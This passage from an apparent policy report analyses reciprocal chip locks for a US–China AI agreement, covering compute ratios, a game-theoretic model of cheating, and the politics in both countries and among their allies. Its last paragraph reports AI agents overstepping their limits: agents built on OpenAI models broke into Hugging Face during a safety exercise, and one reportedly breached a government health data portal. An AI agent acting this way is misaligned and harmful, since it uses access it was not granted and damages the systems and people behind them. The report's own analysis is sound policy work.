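*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) gives a reason to doubt that states would allow most of this. An agreement needs enough monitoring to show that both sides are complying, but that monitoring can also expose weaknesses that the other side might exploit. If one state needs to see more than the other can safely reveal, there is no deal, even when both would prefer to stop arming. The paper finds this problem in Iraq's weapons programs after the Gulf War, the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War.

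Verification would give each side information it could use against the other. An American inspector who accounted for SMIC's wafers would learn its true yields, which process steps cause trouble and which foreign parts it can't replace. Washington could use that information to write its next round of export controls. A Chinese inspector at TSMC would see the methods that SMIC most wants to copy. A full register of data centers, with their power connections, would also be a list of targets for sabotage or attack.

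Declaring locations may be the smaller problem, since both countries can already see each other's biggest sites from space. Yields and supplier lists are more sensitive, but the yield trick in the example shows why inspectors need them.

The best answer so far is to let inspectors check a claim without seeing the data behind it. Harack and colleagues propose a data center that both states have verified and that runs only agreed programs on confidential information. They intend it for checking compliance with rules about AI development, but it could also check factory accounts. SMIC, the memory makers and the packaging firms would send in their records, and the program would report only whether the totals match to within, say, 3 percent. TSMC could do the same without showing Beijing anything about its manufacturing process.

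For sensitive sites, a state could first hand over only a hash of each site's entry in the declaration, the same kind of fingerprint that Cankaya and colleagues use for network traffic. The other side could pick a few hashes at random, and the state would have to reveal those entries and admit inspectors to the sites. The state could not secretly change the other entries afterward. Inspectors would learn how many sites there are, but little about the ones they didn't pick.

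These methods weaken Coe and Vaynman's objection for declared sites. Harack and colleagues think that states could verify rules on data-center computing within about five years of serious effort, though not today. But a confidential calculation is only as accurate as its inputs, so someone still has to check in person that the factory's wafer counter is accurate. The calculation also can't cover a factory that sends no records. To rule out a hidden plant, inspectors need to be able to visit sites that their owners say are irrelevant, and such a site might be a military base that really has nothing to do with AI. Escorts and covered equipment would limit what inspectors see there, but they would still need physical access, which cryptography can't replace.

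## Calculating whether the leader gains from the exchange

Inspectors can't rule out every hidden factory, so the United States would have to decide whether to lock its chips knowing that China might cheat. The decision depends partly on how many chips each side would still have running, which can be calculated. It also depends on how dangerous an open race would be and how badly each state wants to win it, and there are only guesses about those.

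### How much the leader could lock

The Institute for Progress estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 0.9 to 2.3 percent of the 6.89 million B300-equivalents of American-designed chips. If a lock stopped 90 percent of the American chips made that year, and China secretly unlocked every Ascend, the United States would still have 689,000 B300-equivalents running, or 4 to 11 times Huawei's output. If the lock stopped every American chip, the United States would have none running, however large its original lead.

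The break-even share is the fraction of its chips that the leader must keep running to match everything the rival has. On these figures it is at most 2.3 percent, but those figures need two corrections. Chinese designers other than Huawei add about half of Huawei's volume, according to a Bernstein estimate cited by the Institute, and about a quarter of American-designed chips go to partner countries. With both corrections, the Institute expects the United States to get 31 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if no American chips reach China. The break-even share is then 1/31, or about 3 percent.

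American chips do reach China, and the Institute calculated how much different quantities of them would reduce the American advantage. Some of its cases involve the B30A, which Nvidia hoped to sell in China and which has half the performance of a B300. The last column of the table is 1 divided by the advantage.

| American chips reaching China in 2026 | American advantage | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
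| None | 31 times | 3% |
| Smugglers take 4 percent of planned output | 11.7 times | 9% |
| Nvidia sells B30As, at China's pre-2022 share of its revenue | 4.0 times | 25% |
| China stockpiles B30As and total supply can't expand | 1.7 times | 59% |

Washington never approved Blackwell chips such as the B30A for China, but it allowed sales of the older H200. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of that generation, after selling $2.4 billion worth in one quarter. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so those chips have about two-thirds of the computing power of Huawei's estimated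 output for the year. Beijing could admit them at any time, including the week it broke an agreement.

### Stocks, memory and growth

A single year's output also leaves out the chips both countries already own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies owned over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter, so the world total was near 20 million and the five companies had 14 million or more. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100-equivalents. That excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI separately puts at 660,000 in its median estimate.

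China therefore had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at home, or 12 percent of the US stock of 14 million, so 12 percent was the break-even share. If the United States kept only 10 percent of its stock running while all of China's chips ran, it would fall slightly behind, even though 10 percent looks generous compared with Huawei's annual output.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher figure, 2.8 million H100-equivalents with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, because it includes computing that Chinese companies rent remotely. That would raise the break-even share to 20 percent. On November 16, however, the Trump administration moved to limit sales to foreign data centers that plan to give Chinese companies remote access, and in a crisis Washington could try to cut off much of the rented computing. The relevant break-even share after a breach is therefore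 probably closer to 12 percent.

All of these numbers compare arithmetic speed, and Huawei does better by memory speed. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026. Together, they could move data as fast as 482,000 B300s, about twice the 232,000 B300s they would match in arithmetic speed. If every American chip were a B300, Huawei's output by memory speed would equal 7 percent of American output. Immature software probably offsets some of that gain.

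The break-even share will also change over time. It should fall a little by 2028 if Huawei runs out of foreign memory, then rise steeply if China's memory industry meets its most ambitious targets for 2030. A treaty that let the United States leave a fixed percentage of its chips unlocked could be safe when signed but unsafe four years later.

More computing power does not translate directly into better models either. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate from how models compare today that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If they are right, a large advantage in chips has so far produced a modest lead in models, and falling behind in chips for a few weeks might harm the United States less than the ratios suggest.

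### Leaving by making new chips

If China left the agreement openly and its locks held, both countries' locked chips would stop within one license term, and whichever side made unlocked chips faster would come out ahead. The United States would get them first, because TSMC takes three months to turn a wafer into a chip, while an Ascend takes five months by Epoch AI's assumption and eight by JP Morgan's. At 2026 production rates and with Epoch AI's shorter delay, the United States and its partners would have about 19.6 million unlocked H100-equivalents after a year, and Huawei would have about 510,000. China would therefore lose badly from an open exit unless it could stop the production of American chips at the same time, for example by blockading Taiwan.

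A secret exit is much more dangerous. In the earlier example of a mutual veto with 90-day licenses, China secretly unlocks its chips before it stops signing for American ones. Suppose the United States orders new chips without locks on the day China stops signing. With the stocks above and 2026 production rates, American computing power after t days, in millions of H100-equivalents, is

14 × (1 − t/90) until day 90, then 0.0715 × (t − 90)

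and China's is

1.7 + 0.0024 × t

The United States falls behind on day 78 and pulls ahead again on day 118, once TSMC has delivered about four weeks of new chips. The table shows results for other license lengths and for the case where 10 percent of American chips have no lock.

| License length | Falls behind | Pulls ahead again |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | day 6 | day 118 |
| 30 days | day 26 | day 118 |
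| 90 days | day 78 | day 118 |
| 90 days, 10 percent of chips unlocked | day 86 | day 98 |
| 120 days | never | |

With 120-day licenses, new chips arrive just in time to replace the old ones. In general, a license should last longer than the time needed to replace the locked chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that firmware approvals last one to three months, which is slightly too short for the leader in this example.

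These results depend heavily on Taiwan. If it were blockaded, the second half of the American formula would stay close to zero, and the United States would remain behind until it could package enough chips elsewhere. The example also assumes that partner countries give up their quarter of production and that the United States recognizes the breach on the first day.

The location of the lock also affects how soon the cheated state can get unlocked chips. If the lock is on a network card or a separate small die, TSMC can leave it off half-finished chips, and the first unlocked chips could arrive within weeks. If it is built into the logic die, every wafer in the queue would already contain it, so the cheated state would have to start again with new wafers.

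### Aarne and Petrie's model

These comparisons show who would be ahead after a breach but not whether a state should take the risk. To study that, Aarne and Petrie use a simple model from game theory. Two states belong to an agreement, and either can secretly break it. When the other side finds out, the agreement ends and both race to develop AI. Four quantities determine whether cheating pays:

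- U(C) is the value of the agreement to a state when both comply. Aarne and Petrie set it to 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race, meaning a decisive technological lead without a catastrophe.
- P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a war between them or losing control of AI.
- P(W|D) is the probability that a state wins the race if it was the first to defect, or break the agreement.

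Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. A state that cheats therefore gets something only if there is no catastrophe and it also wins. Cooperation holds when the expected value of cheating is less than the value of the agreement:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 0.1. Multiplying 1.5 by the 0.9 chance of avoiding catastrophe gives 1.35, and 1 / 1.35 is 0.74. Each state should therefore comply unless it thinks cheating first would give it at least a 74 percent chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think a good verification system could make such a high chance very unlikely.

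The threshold depends heavily on the value of winning. At U(W) = 2, it drops to 0.56, only slightly better than an even chance. Aarne and Petrie explain that a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might put U(W) anywhere from 2 to 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep what it has would put it near 1. They chose 1.5 as a compromise, but governments that talk about winning an AI race may well value victory at more than 1.5 times the status quo.

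Aarne and Petrie base their estimate of the risk of catastrophe on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They raise this to 10 percent because the respondents were presumably allowing for some international cooperation and probably weren't counting wars caused by AI competition. Using 5 percent instead lowers the threshold only from 0.74 to 0.70.

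The inequality implies that cooperation is stable whatever the chance of winning if P(doom) is greater than 1 − 1/U(W). The paper includes this shortcut but incorrectly gives the threshold as 1/U(W). If winning is worth 4, the risk must be above 75 percent, not 25 percent as the paper's formula implies.

Some of the model's assumptions make agreements look more stable than they would be. The model values being dominated by a rival and being destroyed by AI both at 0, but Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably prefer being dominated. If being dominated were worth 0.3, the threshold in their main example would fall from 0.74 to 0.68. The model also assumes that the agreement removes the major risks from AI. Scher and colleagues warn that if only the United States and China were bound, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years, so the agreement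 might protect both states for only a short time.

Other assumptions make agreements look more fragile. One is that any violation ends the agreement. In practice, the states might treat some breaches as minor, and a state caught cheating could accept unusually intrusive inspections for a while to rebuild trust. Rebuilding trust would be difficult after a serious breach, because discovering one secret data center would raise suspicions about others.

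### When one side is ahead

The two states in the model each have a 50 percent chance of winning an open race, which makes the race worth 0.675 to each of them, well below the 1 they would get from an agreement. But the United States starts far ahead. Aarne and Petrie discuss this case only briefly, and say that joining might still make sense for a state with an 80 percent chance of winning, given plausible values for the other terms. With the values in their main example, however, an open race would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to that state, which is more than it would get by joining.

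The extension below is this report's own, not Aarne and Petrie's, and its inputs are illustrative. Let d be P(doom), and let winning be worth 1.5. The leader wins an open race with probability 0.8. If the rival cheats, it wins with probability 0.6 and the leader wins with probability 0.4. The leader does not plan to cheat and assigns probability q to the rival cheating.

1. Without an agreement, the leader expects 1.5 × (1 − d) × 0.8 = 1.2(1 − d).
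2. If the leader joins and the rival complies, the leader gets 1.
3. If the leader joins and the rival cheats, the leader expects 1.5 × (1 − d) × 0.4 = 0.6(1 − d).
4. Joining is therefore worth (1 − q) + 0.6(1 − d)q, and the leader should join if that is more than 1.2(1 − d).

Solving for q gives

q < [1 − 1.2(1 − d)] / [1 − 0.6(1 − d)]

| P(doom) | Value of an open race | Value if the rival cheats | Leader joins if q is below |
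|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 0.54 | never |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 28% |

If the risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 6, the leader should refuse even a perfect lock, because it expects to do better by racing. Above 1 in 6, the decision also depends on the quality of the lock. At a 20 percent risk, for example, the leader needs to be about 92 percent sure that the rival will comply to accept the exchange.

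A rival with the same values as the leader would have no reason to cheat. At a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, cheating would be worth 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.72 to it, less than the 1 it gets by complying. For cheating to be worthwhile, the rival would have to value winning at more than 2.08, worry much less about catastrophe, or be more confident of success. Estimating q therefore mostly means judging what Beijing wants and believes, which factory inspections reveal little about. Inspections can still lower q by making cheating less likely to succeed.

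### Why a weaker lock can be more stable

The rival's chance of winning rises from 0.2 in an open race to 0.6 after cheating because cheating gives it a head start. The head start lasts for the detection lag plus the unlocking delay, the further time the leader needs to free its own chips. During the detection lag, the leader's chips are still locked to rules that the rival's chips no longer follow. During the unlocking delay, the leader knows about the breach but can't yet use its chips freely. With a mutual veto, the delay is worse because the rival can also switch off the leader's chips.

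A lock that only verifies how chips were used has no unlocking delay, so Aarne and Petrie expect it to be more stable than one that enforces rules. In their symmetrical model, it would keep the first cheater's chance of winning close to 50 percent.

To see how much this matters in the unequal case, suppose each month of head start adds 5 percentage points to the rival's chance of winning. This rate is invented, but the comparison between the rows doesn't depend much on it.

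| Type of lock and head start | Rival's chance of winning | Leader joins at P(doom) 0.2 if q is below | At P(doom) 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing: 5 months to detect, 3 to unlock | 0.60 | 8% | 28% |
| Verifying: 5 months to detect | 0.45 | 12% | 38% |
| Verifying: 2 months to detect | 0.30 | 25% | 60% |

Switching from an enforcing lock to a verifying one helps, but faster detection helps more here. Detection could be quick for chips in declared data centers. Noticing undeclared chips from a factory that hides wafers could take from a few months to several years, and a verifying lock doesn't shorten that time.

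The case against verification is that an agreement based on it could collapse very suddenly. Both states would still own huge numbers of unlocked chips, and as soon as one side left, both could use all of them for whatever the agreement had banned, such as unsafe training methods. Rules enforced by chip locks would slow this down, because each side would first have to break its locks or build new chips.

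Aarne and Petrie take this seriously but point out that if a collapse is more dangerous, states have more reason not to cause one. The extended model shows roughly how much extra danger the leader could accept. If an open race carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and cheating takes five months to detect, a verifying lock is better for the leader unless a sudden collapse would raise that risk above about 42 percent. That threshold is high, but it reflects only the leader's interests. Other countries would also suffer in a catastrophe, without having had a say in the choice of lock.

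Verification would also fail completely if a state could gain a permanent advantage by breaking the rules for a very short time, because detecting the breach afterward would not help. Aarne and Petrie wrote in April 2025 that this didn't seem plausible, since near-real-time checks might leave the state only a few hours. A state with undeclared chips could have months, so their argument applies only to declared chips.

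Combining the two types of lock might work better than using either alone. With a lock that only verifies, the other side can't tell whether chips reported as lost in transit are really lost. Aarne and Petrie suggest denying operating licenses to the missing chips. A license that the other side can block would be valuable for this. If it covered only chips that the owner had reported missing, refusing it would not stop any data center that was operating legally.

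### Terms that change the result

The United States could reduce its risk most directly by leaving some chips unlocked, but the more this reserve protected it, the less the lock would reassure China. In the 90-day example, an unlocked reserve of about 14 percent, or 1.9 million H100-equivalents, would be enough to keep the United States level with China throughout. That reserve would be as large as China's entire chip stock, so if Beijing demanded one of the same size, it would have no chips left to lock. If each side kept 14 percent instead, China would have about 240,000 unlocked H100-equivalents against the American 1.9 million, and Washington could stop signing Chinese licenses from a much stronger position.

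Locking only new chips would leave a large unlocked reserve at first, but its share of the total would shrink quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. If the American stock kept growing at that rate, chips made before the agreement would be a third of the total after one year, less than 14 percent after about 22 months, and a ninth after two years. A lock on new production could therefore serve as a reasonable trial, with a decision before the end of the second year about whether to continue.

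The two sides could also lock their existing chips in stages. If each locked 170,000 H100-equivalents per round, China would have locked all its chips after ten rounds and the United States only 12 percent. If each instead locked 10 percent of its original stock per round, the ratio between their unlocked stocks would stay the same. The first eight rounds would be much less risky for the United States than the later ones. If China had cheated from the beginning, it would have 1.7 million unlocked H100-equivalents, while the United States would have 2.8 million after eight rounds and 1.4 million after nine.

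Stages also give the leader time to learn whether the rival is complying. Suppose Washington starts with a 20 percent estimate that China will cheat, and inspectors would have a 50 percent chance of catching a cheater in each round. After two rounds without a violation, the estimate should fall to

0.2 × 0.25 / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8) = 6 percent

which is low enough to join at a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. But a patient rival would behave well until the last round, when cheating would pay most. Good behavior in the early rounds would then reveal very little, which is another reason to keep a reserve.

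Short licenses stop a cheater's locked chips sooner if its locks hold, but if the locks have failed, short licenses hurt only the side that was cheated. In the example, the United States would be behind for 112 days with seven-day licenses, compared with 40 days with 90-day licenses. A leader that doubts the locks on Ascends should therefore want long licenses, even though they delay security updates and weaken its own threat to stop signing licenses. For locks that don't switch anything off, license length hardly matters, and engineers can issue updates as often as they like.

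Limits on new factories would matter more over time. At 2026 rates, Huawei would need almost two years to make 1.7 million H100-equivalents, but in Epoch AI's optimistic case for China in 2030, it would need less than two months. The threat to stop signing would then be much weaker, since China could replace its present stock almost as fast as the licenses expired. A cap on the number of advanced wafers each side can process would slow that replacement. Beijing would probably accept only if the cap also applied to TSMC, and a cap that stopped TSMC from building in Arizona would leave the United States more exposed to a blockade of Taiwan.

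The rival could also offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leader. Aarne and Petrie note this option but don't say how large the concessions could be. In the extended model with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, the agreement is worth 1 to each side, while an open race is worth 1.08 to the leader and 0.27 to the rival. The rival could therefore give up just under 0.73 and still prefer the agreement, while the leader needs only a little more than 0.08 to join if it is certain that the rival will comply.

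But a rival that pays more also has more reason to cheat. At this level of risk, cheating is worth 0.81 to the rival. If the payments stop when the agreement ends, a rival that pays more than 0.19 would be better off cheating, so the payment has to be between 0.08 and 0.19. If the leader thinks there is a 10 percent chance of cheating anyway, it needs at least 0.14, which is still within that range. At 20 percent it needs about 0.22, which is more than the rival would pay rather than cheat, so no payment works.

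Instead of paying money, China could compensate the United States by locking a larger share of its chips than the United States does, or by accepting stricter inspections, which would also shorten the detection lag. Inspections may be better for the leader than money because they make cheating less likely to succeed, while money only compensates for the risk.

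## Judging whether Washington and Beijing would accept matching locks

Neither government is known to have proposed a reciprocal lock. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, and their governments agreed to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents. But a lock would conflict with the chip policies both sides pursued over the same months, as Congress drafted laws to keep more American chips out of China and Beijing kept steering Chinese companies toward Huawei.

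### What Congress means by a chip lock

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is the American bill closest to a chip lock. It would require chipmakers to track exported AI processors and tell the government if they suspected a prohibited user had obtained them. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), chipmakers could track the chips by inspecting buyers' facilities, collecting company attestations, or having each chip send a signal that reveals its location.

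The Act would only locate chips, so an official who found an accelerator in the wrong country could not switch it off. The rules also would not apply to accelerators that stay in American data centers, which are the chips Beijing would most want locked.

Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, wants to go further. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that he plans a bill for 2027 that would require advanced processors to have a license to operate and to verify it before connecting. A reciprocal lock would also use an operating license, but Foster's plan does not give a foreign government a key.

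Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act by early December. Supporters want to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version already contained it, along with two related bills. But two days later, Newsroom America described all three as still under consideration. The White House had commented on the bills without endorsing them.

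Support for the chip bills grew. On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, as putting the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 percent. That is one advocate's guess, but putting the measures in the bill that authorizes military spending is a sound enough strategy, because Trump wants the spending and would find it hard to veto the bill.

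### How far Nvidia would go

Nvidia has accepted more chip tracking over the past year, but not a kill switch. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should never have them. He argued that a built-in switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states could exploit. A reciprocal lock is such a switch by design, so his argument applies fully. Requiring two signatures would make it harder for one government to abuse the lock, but would not protect against an attacker who found a fault in the hardware.

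Nvidia's public and private positions on tracking differ. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could track the chips, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account.

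Then on November 30, days before Huang was due to testify, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to run Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool now covers more than 100,000 processors. That is a small start, since Nvidia expected to make four to five million AI chips in 2025 alone.

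Huang's testimony also showed how incomplete an American declaration might be. He conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, and said the chips got there through "our customers' customers' customer" (*Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, The Korea Times, 2026). If Nvidia loses track of its chips after two or three resales, Washington could not give Beijing a full list of American-designed accelerators without a much better register.

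Trump would take the company's objections seriously. Huang resigned on November 12, and the board said it didn't intend to bring him back. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board reversed itself within a week, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors.

### What the White House has ruled out

Vance left some room for a deal in 2025, because part of his doubt about an American pause was that China might not pause too. A lock that binds both countries at the same time would address that concern.

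Trump has since opposed limits on AI much more firmly. In September, around the time of Xi's visit to Washington, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he rejected anything that might control or restrain AI, including what he called globalist regulation, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* (2026). He called AI almost entirely good, but acknowledged that it has some bad elements that need careful management.

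This position makes sense given his premises. In the extended version of Aarne and Petrie's model, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning should refuse even a perfect lock if it estimates the risk of catastrophe at one in six or less. Somebody who thinks AI is almost entirely good probably thinks the risk is much lower than that. Better verification would not change his mind, because he isn't refusing out of fear that China would cheat.

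People who do think the risk is higher have become more vocal. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the September summit followed weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation from prominent figures in technology and politics. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for global cooperation on the pace of development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. An Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. But neither Amodei nor Altman is known to have asked for a Chinese veto over his company's data centers, and a company can want a slower race and still fear such a veto.

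Congress's position is just as hard to predict. Democrats won both chambers in November, and more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. In her opening statement at the December 3 hearing, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, said the country must rein in unlimited AI development and attacked Nvidia for putting national security at risk by selling chips to China (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott described a race that the United States must not lose. Warren might support limits at home and Scott would probably oppose them, but both would find it very hard to defend giving Beijing a key.

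If every senator voted, ratifying a formal treaty would take 67 votes. Democrats will have 56 seats, so at least 11 Republicans would have to join them. Trump could sign an executive agreement instead, but his successor could cancel it.

Beijing will have noticed the same problem. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's term ends in January 2029. Petrie and Aarne estimate that built-in locks would not be on most of the chips used for leading models until 2030 at the earliest, so Trump would have left office before the hardware for any deal he signed was ready.

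### What Beijing fears in an American chip

Beijing has already had one public dispute about chip locks, in which it sided with the chip's owner. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a weakened chip designed for Chinese customers. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips, and said American experts had revealed that tracking and remote shutdown were mature technologies. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that the chip had one.

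Chinese commentary at the time also treated the hardware as a weapon against China. In August 2025 Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, said that a hardware backdoor could let someone shut down Nvidia's chips remotely, and that the H20 was neither advanced nor safe. Researchers in Britain and the United States describe the same technology as a way for rivals to reassure each other. The Chinese commentary didn't mention that China might hold a key to American chips in return, which is understandable, since nobody in Washington had offered one.

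The accusation was also convenient for Beijing because it gave officials a security reason to discourage Chinese companies from buying the H20, which left more of the market to Huawei. Beijing has been nearly as wary of the stronger H200. The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026, but none had shipped as of May. Sales began later, but Beijing was still holding up a large batch of H200s in Hong Kong when Nvidia stopped shipping in November.

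If most of the approved chips were H200s, they would have provided about as much computing power as all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Some of the delay may have been on the American side, but Beijing was evidently in no hurry to take chips that would have roughly doubled the year's supply. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to offer China access to American hardware in exchange for a lock.

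Chinese companies have been less cautious, and those that bought smuggled American chips ran them without apparent fear of a hidden switch. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected when the Commerce Department restricted remote access to American chips on November 16. That objection may be consistent with Beijing's caution, because a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia helps it train models without making a data center in Inner Mongolia depend on American hardware.

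Xi talks about AI safety in general terms. He told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should communicate more to guard against the risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. That would be as compatible with no limits on chips as with a lock on both sides' chips.

### Why factories and the chip gap pull in opposite directions

Each Ascend chip that China can make alone reduces what Beijing needs from Washington. Beijing can get chips without signing an agreement, and if it did sign, it could withdraw and build new ones. A country with no chip factories might accept inspectors and an American key to get any accelerators at all, but China doesn't have that reason to agree.

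The gap in capacity gives Beijing a reason to accept matching locks. Epoch AI forecasts that in 2028 the part of Huawei's output that relies on domestic memory will be about 1 percent of Nvidia's output. If computing power decides who leads in AI, and if that lead brings military or economic dominance, then China would gain a great deal from a limit on American chips and lose little from a limit on its own. Beijing would be like Fearon's declining state, which does best by settling before the other side gets stronger.

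Unfortunately, Washington has the least to gain from a deal when it is most likely to win the race, which is also when Beijing most needs one. In Aarne and Petrie's main example, with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and an agreement worth 1 to each side, an open race is worth 1.35 times a state's chance of winning. Each side therefore prefers a reliable agreement only if its own chance of winning is below 74 percent.

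| China's chance of winning an open race | Value of racing to China | Value of racing to the United States | Who prefers a reliable agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 1.22 | China only |
| 20% | 0.27 | 1.08 | China only |
| 30% | 0.41 | 0.95 | both |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.68 | both |

Washington would be interested in matching locks only if China had at least a 26 percent chance. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, that threshold falls to 17 percent. The inputs are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out cheating and the cost of inspections.

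Beijing clearly doesn't behave as if it wants a deal in every row, though these numbers imply that it should. One explanation is that it expects to catch up. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can close the gap, which complicates any talks about cooperation.

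Another explanation is that Beijing doesn't value the agreement at 1. Beijing would have to admit American inspectors to Huawei's production lines and trust a kind of hardware that its own regulator has called a threat. Part of the gap is also tolerable because Chinese companies can fill it with American-designed chips that they buy, smuggle or rent.

### The countries in between

A lock on American chips also needs the consent of the governments whose companies make them, above all Taiwan's. Taipei would have to let TSMC install a component containing Beijing's key, and would have little reason to trust the negotiators. In Shenzhen, Xi pressed Trump on Taiwan, and Trump replied that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence", according to a Xinhua report carried by Global Times. If the two presidents also agreed to put Chinese inspectors in Taiwanese factories, Taiwan would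 suspect that they were deciding its future without it. It might ask for a security guarantee in return, which Beijing would certainly oppose.

The Netherlands and Japan matter more for the Chinese half of the exchange, because a register of Chinese factories would rely on sales records from ASML and Tokyo Electron. A freeze on Chinese capacity would also require the Dutch and Japanese governments to hold back equipment sales and servicing.

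Washington is already asking allies for something similar, and the Dutch are resisting. The MATCH Act, one of the three chip bills, would push allies to stop selling and maintaining advanced chipmaking equipment for China. The Senate version would give Washington 150 days to get allies to comply, plus one waiver of up to 90 days, before the Commerce Department had to impose its own rules. The House version sets 240 days. These details come from *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an article in amuse on X, an opinion newsletter that opposes the bill. The article also reports that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, intended to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15, and that the European Union had joined the Dutch in objecting.

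The same newsletter describes how Washington stopped the sale of an ASML extreme-ultraviolet machine to a Chinese customer during Trump's first term. American law could not block the sale, so American officials showed the Dutch government an intelligence assessment. The export license lapsed and the machine never shipped. If this account is right, evidence and private diplomacy worked. A lock would require a different kind of help, because the Dutch would be supporting an agreement with China instead of a campaign against it. The Dutch government might prefer that, especially if a register of machines let ASML keep some of the sales that the MATCH Act would stop. Washington would then have to worry that those machines made it easier for China to leave the agreement.

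South Korea would mainly have to share sales records from Samsung and SK Hynix, including sales through distributors, so that inspectors could compare memory deliveries with accelerator production. Seoul could agree to that without letting anyone put a foreign key into a Korean product. But the records might reveal how much Korean memory reached Huawei despite American controls, so both companies would want protection from prosecution first.

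None of these governments would be a party to a deal between the two presidents, but Taiwan at least could block one by keeping inspectors out of TSMC. Washington could threaten its allies with the same trade powers it uses for export controls. But if Taiwan accepted a lock under threat, Beijing would have one more reason to doubt that TSMC was following the rules.

### What the 2026 dialogue has produced

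The two governments now have a regular forum for discussing AI, but they call it by different names. In September the White House announced a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, with the next exchange to take place by November. China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In both texts, the governments promised talks on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but kept using its own. Unlike these diplomatic statements, the rules in a guarantee processor would need one agreed definition of every term.

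Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the incident channel would first require each government to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a common threshold for notifying each other, and probably some technical staff. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in July, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

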